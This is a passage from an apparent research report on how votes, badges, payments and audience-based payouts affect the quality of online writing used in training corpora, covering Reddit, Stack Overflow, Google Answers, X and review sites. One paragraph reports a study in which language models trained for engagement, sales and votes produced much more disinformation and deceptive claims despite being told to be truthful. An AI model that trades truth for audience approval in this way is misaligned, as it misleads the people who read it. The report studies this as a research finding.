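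Votes are less of an honour than Gold or an Edelweiss, but people receive far more of them, and some are negative. *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2014) found that downvotes did not make people write better or stop writing. The study used 42 million comments and about 140 million votes from the websites of CNN, Breitbart, the games magazine IGN and the Korean entertainment site Allkpop.

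Bad comments attract downvotes, so people who receive downvotes may simply be bad writers. To get around this problem, the team trained a program to predict a comment's share of upvotes from its words alone. They looked for pairs of comments with almost identical predictions, written by people with similar records, where readers had liked one comment (its share of upvotes was in the top quarter for the site) and disliked the other (bottom quarter). They then compared the next three comments by each writer.

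People commented more often after a bad reception than after a good one, and the program rated the text of their comments lower than before. People whose comments had gone down well did not write more than before, and their comments did not improve significantly. Those who got no reaction were the most likely to leave. People who had a bad reception also gave others more negative votes afterwards, so a downvote could affect the scores of unrelated comments.

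The measure of text quality is rather rough. Cheng and colleagues asked paid workers to rate 171 comments as good or bad. The program's predictions accounted for only 25 percent of the variation in their ratings, and the actual votes accounted for 12 percent. The predictions also reflect what readers of these sites tend to like, which may have little to do with accuracy. Still, readers' grudges against certain writers do not alone explain the drop in quality, because the program had no information about who wrote each comment.

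Upvotes looked more useful on Reddit. In *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?*, Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan (2024) studied 11 million posts from the summer of 2020, in the 100 forums that gave out the most Gold. They matched people whose post scored in the top quarter for its forum that month with people from the same forum whose post scored in the bottom half. The matching also took into account how often people had posted, their usual scores, the age of their accounts and the common phrases in their posts, among other things. They then compared how each group's behaviour changed over the next two weeks.

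The team estimated that the people with high-scoring posts later received scores 57 percent higher than they would have otherwise. They also posted 2.2 percent more per day, and moderators removed 2.6 percent fewer of their posts per day. These effects were small compared with the ordinary differences between people. Scores rose by 0.14 standard deviations, and posting and removals changed by less than 0.05. Newer users showed the largest increases in posting and the largest drops in removals.

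The rise in scores is hard to interpret because Lambert and colleagues could not assign votes at random. Someone who has just worked out what a forum likes will write a high-scoring post, followed by several more, even if the votes have no effect. Matching people on their earlier scores can't detect a change that first appears in the post being studied. Members of the comparison group had also just written posts that did badly. If this discouraged them, their discouragement would explain part of the difference between the groups. The team acknowledges that it could not account for every outside influence, and it doesn't claim that highly upvoted posts are accurate.

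Upvotes may have been followed by higher scores on Reddit but not on the news sites partly because the researchers measured scores differently. Cheng and colleagues used the share of votes that were positive, which was usually already 100 percent for comments in their top quarter. By that measure, a writer who went from 10 upvotes to 1,000 with no downvotes would show no improvement. Lambert and colleagues used the total score, which has no upper limit. The 2.2 percent increase in volume is close to no increase. The experiment by Wachs and colleagues gives better evidence that upvotes encourage people to post again, because the upvotes were random.

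The Reddit studies also differ on whether rewarded people repeat themselves. Burtch and colleagues found that Gold made people's posts more like the one that had won it. Lambert and colleagues found no significant change after Gold, and after a high score people's posts became 0.34 percent less similar. Burtch and colleagues' experiment deserves more weight because it gave awards at random, particularly since many Reddit posts contain too little text for a reliable comparison. The findings do overlap in one respect, as newer users in Lambert and colleagues' data stayed closer to their successful post than established users did.

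Similarity measures capture little about tone, which may be what readers reward. In *How Social Learning Amplifies Moral Outrage Expression in Online Social Networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users of Twitter (now X). When people got more approval for expressing outrage, they were more likely to express it again later. They also adjusted their outrage to what was normal among the people they followed and talked to. The team found the same kinds of learning in two experiments with 240 participants, which makes it less likely that the pattern on Twitter arose only because angry people have angry friends. This effect on style would carry over to a corpus even if the developer never saw the likes. The researchers did not test whether the outraged tweets were less accurate.

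### Rewards for accuracy

Globig, Holtz and Sharot (2023), in *Changing the Incentive Structure of Social Media Platforms to Halt the Spread of Misinformation*, tested a reward that, unlike those described so far, depended at least partly on whether a post was true. In six experiments with 951 participants, they added "trust" and "distrust" buttons to a simulated social media site. People may like a post because it is funny or because they agree with it, but clicking "trust" is a more direct judgment of whether it is true.

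The buttons made people more discerning, widening the gap between the proportions of true and false posts they shared. The researchers found no loss of engagement. We would expect this from the multitask model when a site rewards checking as well as visible effort.

This evidence is encouraging, but it concerns only the sharing of existing posts. Checking an answer while writing it takes much more work than deciding not to share a dubious headline. The reward also depends on readers knowing what to trust. They may be able to recognize a false news story, but the plumber in the earlier example would probably have earned plenty of trust for the leaking boiler on the first evening.

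### The effects side by side

A blank in the table means that the researchers did not measure that outcome for that reward. "Strength of evidence" refers to the evidence that the reward caused the effects shown, not to their size or importance.

| Reward | Effect on volume | Effect on style | Effect on accuracy | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow badges for voting | More votes before the badge and fewer after, among a minority of winners | | | Moderate: detailed records, but no random assignment |
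| Likes on BoardGameGeek | More text | Longer, politer and more complex | | Moderate to weak: no random assignment, and only three days of text |
| GitHub streak counters | Longer streaks and slightly more weekend work | More days with a single small contribution | | Moderate: sudden removal, but no comparison group |
| Reddit Gold | 6.6% higher probability of posting again | Longer posts, closer to the one that won | | Strong for the direction, uncertain for the change in length |
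| Wikipedia's Edelweiss award | 42% of newcomers active the next month, against 35% without it | | | Strong: random assignment, but a single experiment |
| Wikipedia barnstars | 60% more work from top editors, but lower retention of less active ones | | | Fairly strong: random assignment, with mixed results |
| High scores on Reddit | 2.2% more posts per day | Almost no change in similarity to the successful post | | Moderate to weak: matched groups |
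| Downvotes on news comments | More comments | Worse text, as judged by a program | | Moderate: matched pairs and a rough measure of quality |
| Approval for outrage on Twitter | | More outrage | | Moderate: large observational studies and small experiments |
| "Trust" and "distrust" buttons | No loss of engagement | | Better separation of true from false posts when sharing | Strong for sharing, untested for writing |

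## How payments change what people write

Points and badges matter most to people who already care about a site, but anyone can use money. How a payment affects writing depends on what it rewards. Google Answers, a question-and-answer service that closed in 2006, paid a fee for each answer, and some shops give customers a coupon for each review. X and Facebook pay according to the size of each post's audience, so the same person may earn nothing from one post and a good deal from another.

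Suppose a writer publishes n posts and puts effort e into each, at a cost of c(e) per post. If the site pays a fee f for every post it accepts, the writer gains

n·(f − c(e)).

More effort only adds to the cost, so the writer does best by putting in the least effort the site will accept and writing as many posts as possible. If the site instead pays r per view, and a post with effort e can expect V(e) views, the gain is

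n·(r·V(e) − c(e)).

When a platform pays by the view, writers have a financial reason to put more work into a piece as long as the extra views earn enough to justify the effort. At a hypothetical rate of $2 per thousand views, a sharper opening line that attracts 3,000 more views earns the writer another $6, whereas it would earn nothing extra under a fixed fee.

A fixed fee per post tends to produce many short, adequate posts, while payment by audience size tends to produce posts that people want to look at. Neither scheme rewards checking facts unless the site rejects false posts or readers avoid them. Pride, habit and reputation also influence what people write, so the effects of each scheme need to be measured.

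### Buying answers

On Google Answers, a user offered between $2 and $200 for an answer to a question. A researcher selected by Google could claim the question, answer it and keep 75 percent of the price. *Knowledge Market Design* (Chen, Ho and Kim, 2008) tested whether higher prices led to better answers.

The team took 100 real questions from the Internet Public Library, a nonprofit reference service. Each had taken the team's assistants between ten and thirty minutes to answer, so someone who worked harder could give a better answer. In 2005 the team posted 25 questions under each of four payment terms: $20, $30, $20 plus a guaranteed $10 tip, and $20 plus a $10 tip for a satisfactory answer. Each question came from a new username so that the people answering could not recognize the asker.

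The team received 75 usable answers. Graduate students trained in library reference work rated these and 125 answers from Google's public archive, without seeing the prices or the researchers' names. Eight people judged each answer on criteria such as whether it covered the whole question and cited credible sources.

Chen and colleagues concluded that higher prices led to longer answers but not better ones, and the published version, Chen, Ho and Kim (2010), has the same conclusion. The evidence on length is weaker than this suggests. In the 75 answers from the experiment, each extra dollar went with 7.5 more words, but the plausible effect of a $10 increase ranged from about 380 fewer words to 530 more. The relationship is clear, at almost 13 extra words per dollar, only when the analysis includes the archive answers. Askers in the archive had set their own prices, and they probably offered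 more for market statistics than for advice on getting rid of ants. The higher-priced answers may have been longer because the questions needed more detail.

The finding on quality is also limited, because the experiment compared only $20 with $30 and the data do not rule out an improvement of about a third of a standard deviation. The promise of a tip had no clear effect on length or quality either. The researcher's average rating from earlier askers did predict quality, but the experiment did not assign those ratings at random, so they may just show that some researchers were better at the job.

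Price may also affect whether a question gets answered. In the team's list of questions, 23 of the 25 priced at $30 have usable answers, compared with only 17 of the 25 priced at $20 without a tip. The sample is small, so the gap could be due to chance. Among 10,317 questions from the archive, researchers had answered 38 percent of those priced at $5 or less and 46 percent of those above $100, a modest difference for such a large increase in price.

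Harper, Raban and colleagues (2008) found in *Predictors of answer quality in online Q&A sites* that paying more led to better answers, and that answers on Google Answers were typically better than those on the free sites they studied.

Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the disagreement. One is that Harper's team used undergraduate English students as raters, who may have taken length as a sign of quality. Earlier research on Yahoo! Answers gives this some support, since length alone predicted which answer askers chose as best about 62 percent of the time. The other is that Harper's raters judged the official answer together with the comments below it, which other users wrote for free, so the ratings can't isolate the effect of payment.

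If the first explanation is right, the two experiments may have found much the same thing, with one set of raters giving more credit for length than the other. But that explanation comes from one side of the dispute, and neither team tested it by swapping raters. The comparison with free sites has another problem, because Google chose its researchers as well as paying them. A developer with an archive of paid answers therefore has little reason to treat price as a measure of accuracy, especially for the longest answers, since researchers can add length when they don't know how to improve the content.

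### Buying reviews

Reviews are easier to study than answers because a shop can ask thousands of customers to write the same kind of text. For *Stimulating Online Reviews by Combining Financial Incentives and Social Norms* (2018), Burtch, Hong and colleagues worked with a Chinese online retailer of children's clothes and randomly divided 2,000 customers into five groups of about 400. One group received no message after a purchase, and the others received a text message asking for a review. Some messages offered a coupon worth 10 yuan, about $1.50, and some mentioned that 3,786 other buyers had written reviews in the past month. The coupon did not depend on the review's content or length.

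| Message | Reviews received | Typical length in Chinese characters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 9 |
| Request only | 27 | 9 |
| Request and coupon | 73 | 8 |
| Request and number of other reviewers | 41 | 14 |
| Request, coupon and number of other reviewers | 70 | 14 |

The typical length is a geometric mean calculated from the team's regression. A few very long reviews affect a geometric mean less than they would an ordinary average. One Chinese character is roughly equivalent to one English word.

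The coupon almost tripled the number of reviews but did not make them longer. Reviews from customers who got only the coupon were slightly shorter than those from customers who received only a request, though that difference could easily be chance. Hearing about other reviewers made people's reviews nearly 50% longer, whether or not they also got a coupon. Two assistants who did not know which message each customer had received rated the reviews for helpfulness. Longer reviews generally scored higher, and once the team took length into account, the type of message made no clear difference to the scores.

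This fits the formula for a fixed fee quite well, as the coupon persuaded more people to do the minimum. It does not show that paying someone makes that person write less carefully, because the customers who responded may have been people who would always have written eight words. If so, the payment had a selection effect and no incentive effect on length.

Burtch and colleagues tried to separate these effects in a second experiment, with 1,193 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They asked the workers for feedback on a survey and offered some of them 4 cents. The money again brought in more writers, with 95 responses compared with 66 for a plain request. In three of the groups, the invitation mentioned both the money and the number of people who had already responded. After agreeing to write, people in one of these groups saw a reminder of the money,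 and people in another saw a reminder of the other respondents. Since they had already decided to take part, any difference in what they wrote would have to be an incentive effect.

People reminded of the money wrote somewhat less, which is consistent with crowding out. But most of the differences tested between the two reminders were not statistically significant, and the team describes the results as "by no means clear-cut". A stronger test would need more people and probably a payment of more than 4 cents.

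### What happened when a site began to pay

A short experiment can't show what happens when payment becomes a normal part of a site. *Extrinsic versus Intrinsic Rewards for Contributing Reviews in an Online Platform* (Khern-am-nuai and colleagues, 2018) studies a review site that suddenly began paying for reviews. Burtch and colleagues, describing an earlier version of the paper, say the site belonged to the electronics retailer Best Buy and that each review earned points worth 50 cents.

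Because the site started paying everyone at once, there was no unpaid group to compare. The researchers used reviews on Amazon instead, in a method called difference-in-differences. They measured how much reviews changed on the paying site, then subtracted the change on Amazon over the same period:

effect = (paying site after − paying site before) − (Amazon after − Amazon before).

In an invented example, the average rating rises from 4.0 to 4.3 stars on the paying site and from 4.0 to 4.1 on Amazon, so the estimated effect is 0.2 stars. The method works only if ratings on the two sites would otherwise have changed by the same amount, so a sale or a new product range on one site could distort the result.

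After payment began, reviews became more positive and their quality fell. Existing reviewers took part less, but the quality of their reviews did not fall, and the site gained more new reviewers. Most of the drop in quality therefore seems to have come from a change in who wrote reviews, as in the earlier example of the medical forum. The existing reviewers' lower participation is consistent with crowding out, though they may also have disliked seeing their reviews among so many paid ones.

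It is less certain that the payment made people flatter the products. After it began, a disproportionate number of the new reviews were of highly rated products, so the average rating could have risen even if every reviewer was honest. The result also seems to have changed between versions of the study. *Incentives can reduce bias in online employer reviews*, by Marinescu, Klein and colleagues, reports that an earlier version found statistically similar distributions of ratings before and after the payments. In Amazon data collected by Burtch and colleagues, paid reviews were more positive than unpaid ones, but they found no such difference in their own two experiments.

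### When payment makes reviews more representative

Unpaid reviews are also a biased sample, because people who love or hate something are more likely to write about it than people who find it acceptable. Payment gives this last group a reason to write too.

In an invented example, a shop sells 1,000 kettles. Two hundred customers would give theirs five stars, 600 would give it three, and 200 would give it one. Without payment, 10 percent of the customers who would give five stars or one star write a review, compared with 2 percent of those who would give three. The shop gets 20 five-star, 12 three-star and 20 one-star reviews. Only 23 percent of its reviews give three stars, although 60 percent of its customers would.

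Now the shop offers a coupon, which raises every customer's chance of writing a review by 15 percentage points. The shop then receives 50 five-star, 102 three-star and 50 one-star reviews. About half are moderate, so the coupon has corrected most of the selection effect.

But suppose the payment that brings in the missing customers also makes people feel grateful, and half of the 102 moderate customers give five stars instead of three. The share of three-star reviews falls back to 25 percent, and the average rises from 3.0 to 3.5 stars. That average is less accurate than the average of the unpaid reviews, which was right because the enthusiasts and the angry customers happened to cancel each other out.

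Marinescu and colleagues looked for the correcting effect on Glassdoor, a website where people review their employers. Glassdoor lets a first-time visitor see three items, such as salaries or reviews, and then asks for a contribution before showing any more. It rewards each contribution with access rather than cash. The researchers compared reviews written right after this request with reviews written without it, using 188,623 reviews from 2013 to 2016.

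The voluntary reviews were more extreme than the rewarded ones. After adjusting for age, education, industry and other characteristics, they were 4.3 percentage points more likely to give five stars and 1.4 points more likely to give one star. Their average rating was only 0.035 stars higher, but the difference was enough to change how some industries ranked. Advertising and marketing ranked above consulting in the voluntary reviews but below it in the rewarded ones.

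These figures may understate the effect, because some of the "voluntary" reviewers had seen Glassdoor's request on an earlier visit. A bigger problem is that the comparison doesn't show which set of reviews is more accurate. Someone who wants to see more salaries may click three stars because it takes no thought, which would also make rewarded reviews look more moderate.

Marinescu and colleagues ran an experiment with 639 Mechanical Turk workers who also had ordinary jobs. Some had to review their main employer or lose the 20 cents they were earning for the study. None of them refused, so their reviews show what that whole group thought. The others could decline without losing money. The researchers also offered some people in each group a further reward or gave them a reason to help others.

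The voluntary reviews written without any incentive were more negative than the compulsory ones. Offering an extra 15 cents, or asking people to think about how their review would help others, increased the response rate and brought the ratings closer to those of the compulsory reviews. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because each of the 12 versions of the experiment had just over 50 people. On Glassdoor, the bias was in the opposite direction, with voluntary reviews slightly more positive than rewarded ones, so a developer could not correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from the rating of every unpaid review.

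In the review studies, paying for each contribution has mixed but fairly consistent effects. It brings in people who would otherwise have written nothing, which helps if a developer wants to know what customers in general think, but does harm if those people had little to say. Whether payment also biases individual reviews probably depends on who pays. An employee rewarded by Glassdoor for reviewing an employer owes the employer nothing for the reward, whereas a customer given a coupon by a shop may feel some obligation to the shop.

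These studies measured the ratings, length and helpfulness of reviews, but none checked whether the reviews described the products accurately. A developer who wants product descriptions, rather than a fair average of opinions, might reasonably prefer ten long unpaid reviews to a hundred paid reviews of eight words each.

### Paying by the size of the audience

Some services mix the two kinds of payment. *Towards Monetary Incentives in Social Q&A Services* (2017) covers 220,000 questions, worth about $1 million in total, on services where users pay experts for answers. Other people can pay to listen to an answer, and the asker gets a share. The payments brought quick answers from experts, but also led some users to game the system aggressively for profit. An asker who earns from listeners can profit without wanting the answer, by choosing a question that many people will pay to hear answered.

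Social networks can pay people based solely on audience size. X has changed its payment rules so much that people posting in different years had different incentives.

| | Creator Revenue Sharing | Original Content Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| In force | July 2023 to September 7, 2026 | From September 8, 2026 |
| What earned money | At launch, advertisements shown in the replies to a post | Views by paying subscribers in the home feed |
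| Views needed to join | 15 million in three months at launch, later 5 million | 500,000 in 90 days, from verified users in the home feed, not counting views of replies |
| Followers needed | 500 at launch, later 500 verified | 500 verified |
| Copied or compiled posts | Could earn money | Excluded |

The launch rule, which YugaTech describes, made replies valuable because advertisements there earned money only when people opened the replies. A post that starts an argument gives people a reason to open them. *X creates a new revenue model for creators* (Mercante, 2026) reports that under the old programme people could earn money by repeating others' content, collecting news or deliberately provoking anger. *X Original Content Rewards* (Akdogan, 2026) adds that a sharp reply under a big account could earn more than a thoughtful original post.

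X tried to fix the old programme before replacing it. Sizov (2026) reports in *X замінює стару програму розподілу доходів на винагороди за оригінальний контент* that X cut payments in April 2026 to clickbait accounts and to aggregators, which mostly collect other people's posts. X had also planned to give more weight to views from a creator's own region, but its owner, Elon Musk, reversed the plan after popular accounts complained. Allegra Jacchia, who leads X's work on products for creators, wrote that the incentives had become misaligned and that starting again was better than adding more rules and exceptions. Jacchia told Mercante that the new programme should favour "quality over quantity".

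Under the new rules, X doesn't pay for posts that reproduce someone else's work, change a word or two of it, or compile it without adding much. Commentary still qualifies if it adds the writer's own perspective. The company also doesn't pay for advice on making money from X, and it can remove people who repeatedly ask others to like, reply or repost.

X's decision to stop paying for copied text may improve the site for readers more than it improves a training corpus. Developers such as the Olmo 3 team already remove exact and near copies, so they would have removed much of this text anyway. Original text also isn't necessarily accurate. A writer's own mistaken theory qualifies for payment, while a careful digest of other people's reporting may earn nothing.

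X does refuse to pay for misleading posts, but how well this works depends on how many of them the company and its users catch. Let q be the chance that a false post loses its payment, and suppose a true post would get V views and a false one m·V. The false post still earns more on average if

(1 − q)·m > 1.

If false posts attract one and a half times as many views as true ones, X has to catch more than a third of them to remove the advantage. If they attract three times as many, it has to catch more than two thirds. The calculation leaves out the risk of losing access to the programme altogether, which matters more to someone who earns a large regular income from it. It also assumes that writers know which posts are false, and a penalty can't deter honest mistakes, though it might encourage people to check.

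Because only subscribers' views count, we also expect writers to move towards the subjects and opinions that subscribers like. This would affect a corpus even if every post were original and true.

Facebook's parent company, Meta, also pays by audience, and its payments to Facebook creators came to nearly $3 billion in 2025. That total includes payments for videos and pictures, so it is a poor measure of how much money goes to text. Like X, Meta has tried to stop people from making money by copying. In July 2025 it announced that it would temporarily stop paying accounts that repeatedly reused other people's text, photos or videos, and would show their posts to fewer people.

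Payments from Reddit's Contributor Program depend on gold that readers choose to give. A reader who opens a post out of irritation adds to its audience figures on X, but is unlikely to give the writer gold on Reddit. Reddit's payments should therefore reward provocation less than X's do. They may still reward jokes and popular opinions, because readers can give gold for any reason.

### Measuring the effect of audience pay

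Reports on X's old payment programme describe what people did and what the rules allowed. They establish that people could earn money by provoking others, but a developer can't use them to work out how much of the provocation the payments caused. People were already provoking one another on the site before X began sharing advertising money in July 2023.

To measure how payments change what people write, researchers would have to follow the same accounts through a change in the rules and compare them with similar accounts that were never paid. They could do this with the September 2026 switch, because the old programme ended on a fixed date. They could compare the share of copied posts, the number of replies and the rate of Community Notes in the months before and after.

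X stopped accepting people into the old programme on August 7, a month before it closed, so some may have changed their habits early, which would complicate the results. Writers also have to apply for the new programme, and those who expect to do well are the most likely to try. If the accounts in it post better material, this could be a selection effect.

Comparing accounts just above and just below 500,000 views would only partly solve the problem. Someone with 450,000 views has a strong reason to post more, just as a Stack Overflow user does when close to earning a badge. Unpaid users nearest the threshold may respond as strongly to the prospect of payment as paid users do to the payment itself. A better comparison group might be users in countries where the programme isn't available who write in the same language about similar subjects.

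### When a model does the writing

All the schemes so far are based on the assumption that writing takes effort. If people can use a language model to produce acceptable text with almost no effort, many contributions that were previously not worth making become profitable.

Let R be the reward for a successful contribution, s the chance that it succeeds, and c the cost of producing it. It is worth submitting whenever

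s·R > c.

Suppose a software project pays $1,000 for a report of a security flaw. An expert who spends $400 worth of time on a report needs a 40 percent chance of success to break even, so it makes sense to check that the flaw is real. Someone who produces a report with a model for $2 needs only a 0.2 percent chance. They can send 500 unchecked reports for $1,000, recover that cost if one is right, and make a profit if two are. The project has to read them all, which takes 500 hours if each report takes an hour.

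The curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data, began paying for reports of security flaws in 2019 and stopped at the end of January 2026. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that the share of reports that turned out to be real had fallen from more than 15 percent to less than 5 percent in 2025. He had complained repeatedly about reports written by AI, but said the aim of ending payments was to remove the incentive to submit poorly researched reports, whether or not a model had written them.

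The curl figures fit the inequality, and so does Stenberg's response, which was to reduce R. But the figures don't show how many of the bad reports came from models, or that the payments attracted all of them. A project could also raise c, for example by charging a small deposit that it returns for any serious report. Better models should increase s, since more of what they find will be real. That would make the average report more useful but also give people a reason to send more of them.

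For payment by audience, a post breaks even at c/r views, its cost divided by the payment per view. At the invented rate of $2 per thousand views, a post that takes $20 worth of time needs 10,000 views, and one that costs 2 cents needs 10. At the lower cost, a person can make money from obscure subjects that no paid writer would have covered, without knowing anything about them. An expert who never had time to write can use the same tools, so quality doesn't have to fall. But the expert still has to spend time checking the text, and someone who doesn't check can produce far more of it.

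X refuses to pay for posts that were "created or posted using automated means". This rule is easy to apply to an account that publishes every thirty seconds, but much harder to apply to a person who asks a model for ten drafts and pastes in the best one. The entry requirements may do more to limit mass production, because each new account needs a subscription, 500 verified followers and half a million views before it can earn anything. They don't limit an established account that starts using a model.

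A model can also learn directly from what wins an audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had language models compete at selling products, running election campaigns and writing social media posts. Other models acted as the audience and chose between the competing texts, and the researchers trained the models that wrote them on the results.

Training the models to increase engagement, sales and vote share worked, but it also made their texts less truthful. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5 percent and disinformation by 188.6 percent. In marketing, sales rose by 6.3 percent and deceptive claims by 14 percent. In election campaigns, vote share rose by 4.9 percent and disinformation by 22.3 percent. This happened even though the models had instructions to be truthful.

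The disinformation figures are relative increases, so a large one can start from a small base. The readers were also simulated, and real people might notice more of the false claims or care more about them. Still, the experiment shows that misleading posts don't require a dishonest author. El and Zou rewarded approval and did not ask for disinformation, but some of the texts that won approval contained false claims.

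Someone paid according to audience size can repeat this process without training a model, by trying several prompts, seeing which posts earned the most at the next payout, and reusing the prompts behind them. After a few months, the account may be publishing claims that its owner never thought of and has never checked.

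## Checking whether a vote score measures quality

People can get many upvotes for publishing claims they never checked. Before using votes to sort good text from bad, a developer needs to know how much of a score comes from the text rather than the circumstances in which people read it.

### What goes into a score

If v people see a post, a share u of them vote it up and a share d vote it down, its score is

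v·(u − d).

The number of views depends on how early the post appeared, how high it sits on the page and how many people visit the thread. The shares u and d depend on how good the post is, but also on how it is written and on the votes readers can already see.

Suppose answer A has 1,000 views and 2 percent of its readers upvote it, while answer B has 200 views and 5 percent upvote it. Nobody downvotes either one. A's score is 20 and B's is 10, so a threshold of 15 keeps A and drops B, although B's readers were two and a half times as likely to upvote. With 1,000 views and its 5 percent upvote rate, B would have scored 50.

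Votes also bring views. Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, gives the formula by which Reddit ordered the posts in a forum at the time:

log(upvotes − downvotes) − age/750,

with age in minutes. If the logarithm is to base 10, going from 1 net upvote to 10 lifts a post as much as going from 10 to 100. Either step makes up for 12.5 hours of age. A handful of early votes can therefore put a post in front of far more people than the same number of votes a day later.

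Vote scores also depend on luck. Stoddard compared articles on Hacker News, a site where people share and vote on technology links, that had reached exactly 3 upvotes within half an hour of submission. These articles had nearly the same ranking score, so the page on which they entered the main list depended on what else was there. Those that started on the first page finished with a median of 35 upvotes, compared with 5 for the second page and 4 for the third.

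Reposts also show this problem, because the same content can get different scores. *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018), a review of research on the site, cites a finding that Reddit users overlooked 52 percent of the site's most popular links the first time someone submitted them. A developer who finds several copies of a post should look at all their scores before discarding the post, since the first copy may have scored low only because few people saw it.

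### Voters who follow other voters

Herding, in which voters follow earlier votes instead of judging for themselves, is hard to detect in ordinary data because a comment with many early upvotes may simply be good. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor avoided this problem in a 2013 experiment. They gave randomly chosen comments an artificial vote as soon as they could, then compared them with untouched ones. The experiment ran for five months on a news site similar to Reddit and covered 101,281 comments.

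According to MIT News, the next person to see an artificially upvoted comment was 32 percent more likely to upvote it. This is a relative increase, so a 5 percent chance would become 6.6 percent. The upvoted comments finished with ratings 25 percent higher on average.

Artificial downvotes had no such lasting effect. Taylor (2013), in the *Science* paper on social influence bias, explains that some readers followed the downvote while others corrected it with an upvote, and the two reactions cancelled out. The team also found little sign that an artificial upvote had merely drawn in people who vote positively anyway, and evidence that the same groups of users had become more favourable.

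Herding appeared in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those about economics, IT, entertainment or general news. The IT result is weak evidence that votes on programming answers are less prone to herding, since commenting on technology news is quite different from testing someone's code. The sociologist Duncan Watts suggested that upvotes may have persisted because users of this site tended to vote positively.

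When a developer selects posts by a fixed score threshold, a 25 percent boost matters mostly for posts that would otherwise score just below it. If the threshold is 15, one lucky early upvote could lift a comment that would have scored 12 into the selection, but it would make no difference to a comment that would have scored 2 or 40.

### How much information survives

All this might suggest that scores are mostly noise. Stoddard expected a fairly weak link between popularity and quality, and found a stronger one.

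He needed to estimate how many votes each article would have received if every article had been seen equally often. For about two weeks in 2014, he recorded the votes and positions of articles on Hacker News and several Reddit forums every ten minutes. He then fitted a model in which the expected number of new votes in each interval is

exp(p + q + b·age + c·log(score)).

Here p depends on the article's position on the page, and q is fixed for each article wherever it appears. The effects of age and of the score readers can see are captured by b and c. Because the same article moves up and down the list, the model can separate the votes it gets for its position from those it gets for its content.

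Stoddard couldn't know the true quality of a Reddit post, so he tested the method on an earlier experiment with songs. Listeners in eight separate groups had seen the songs ranked by their own group's downloads, and a ninth group had seen them in random order with no download counts. The model used data from the first eight groups to predict downloads in the ninth. Its predictions were too low overall but accurate about how the songs compared with one another.

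On the real sites, the rank correlation between estimated quality and final score ranged from 0.54 in Reddit's world news forum to 0.80 on Hacker News. A correlation of 1 would mean that the articles were in the same order whether ranked by estimated quality or by score. Few mediocre articles became very popular, and few good ones that received a reasonable amount of attention finished near the bottom.

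That last condition excludes a lot of text, since only 1,500 of the about 5,000 articles submitted to Hacker News during the study reached the main ranking. The correlations may also be somewhat too high, because Stoddard estimated quality from the same votes that make up the score, so a chance run of upvotes would raise both the estimate and the score. Still, the results support treating a high score as decent evidence that readers liked a post. A low score is much weaker evidence that readers disliked it, unless many of them saw it.

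### Popular answers that are wrong

Quality in Stoddard's sense means appeal to voters. To find out whether votes also track accuracy, someone has to check the posts.

In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (2019), Fischer, Wang and colleagues did this for Stack Overflow answers containing Java security code. They used a program to find code that appeared in two or more similar copies, then labelled it by hand. They counted an answer as insecure if it contained any code with a known weakness, such as an encryption key that was too short. Of 1,429 answers, 644 were insecure.

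The insecure answers had an average score of 14 and the secure ones 5, but a rank-based test found no clear difference between the two groups (p = 0.97). A few very popular insecure answers probably pulled up the average. It is safer to conclude that the votes did not distinguish secure answers from insecure ones than that voters prefer insecure code.

Acceptance by the asker was no better a guide to security. Of the 536 accepted answers, 45 percent were insecure, the same share as in the whole sample. Reputation was a slightly better guide. Users with at least 20,000 points wrote 208 of the answers, and 34 percent of these were insecure, compared with 47 percent of everyone else's. In a corpus restricted to these users, about a third of the security answers would still be insecure.

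Code that sets up encrypted web connections had the worst results, with 355 of 505 answers insecure. A common answer makes the program accept every security certificate, including forged ones. The error message disappears, so the asker is happy and other readers upvote, but they see no sign that the connection is no longer protected. Fischer and colleagues examined the largest group of near-identical insecure answers and found that askers had accepted 13 of the 32. One answer included a warning, six had a warning in the comments, and 25 had none. A developer who removes comments from the corpus would lose most of these warnings.

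These findings cover only repeated Java code from 2008 to 2017. The labels also reflect what people knew at the time of the study. Most of the 17 insecure answers from 2008 and 2009 used techniques that researchers showed to be unsafe in 2011 and 2012, so early voters could hardly have known to downvote them.

Other answers become obsolete because software changes. In *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) searched for comments containing words such as "deprecated" and "outdated", and found 52,177 answers that readers had apparently flagged. One, shown with a score of 150, was about where to load web code from. A reader called it "horribly out of date" in 2014.

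Of the flags, 58.4 percent came within a day of the answer, so many answers were probably obsolete from the start. Askers had accepted 44.1 percent of the flagged answers, and the team found no case in which an asker later switched to a different one. In the 669 confirmed cases the team read, users had updated only 20.5 percent of the answers and added a new answer in 6.3 percent of cases, after an average of 118 days.

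An answer might collect 40 upvotes before the function it recommends is removed, then 2 upvotes and 6 downvotes afterward. Its total score of 36 would pass almost any threshold. If the archive records the date of each vote, counting only votes cast since the removal gives −4. This works only when enough people are still voting, and a low recent score doesn't always justify deleting the answer. Zhang and colleagues judged that 63.8 percent of the obsolete answers could still help people using older software.

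### What voters like in the writing

Style also affects votes, and a recent audit of Reddit Answers lets us see which styles gain from selection. This is the site's AI search feature, which finds relevant comments and combines them into a single reply. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) asked it 10,000 questions based on real posts from 20 advice and support forums. They repeated each question three times and collected the threads that Reddit Answers drew on, which contained 14.68 million comments.

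The researchers compared comments within the same thread to see which traits went with a higher score and which went with selection by Reddit Answers. Voters and the system largely agreed on style, favouring formal language and disfavouring first-person accounts and positive emotion. But voters slightly favoured toxic comments, while the system showed no preference overall and slightly disfavoured them when choosing among equally visible comments.

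The system had 49 percent higher odds of selecting a comment that was one standard deviation more formal than average, and 21 percent lower odds of selecting one that was one standard deviation higher in personal experience. The vote score mattered much more. A rise of one standard deviation in a comment's rank by score within its thread multiplied the odds by 2.88. The typical selected comment outscored 91 percent of its thread and appeared 1.2 hours after the post, compared with 5.9 hours for unselected comments.

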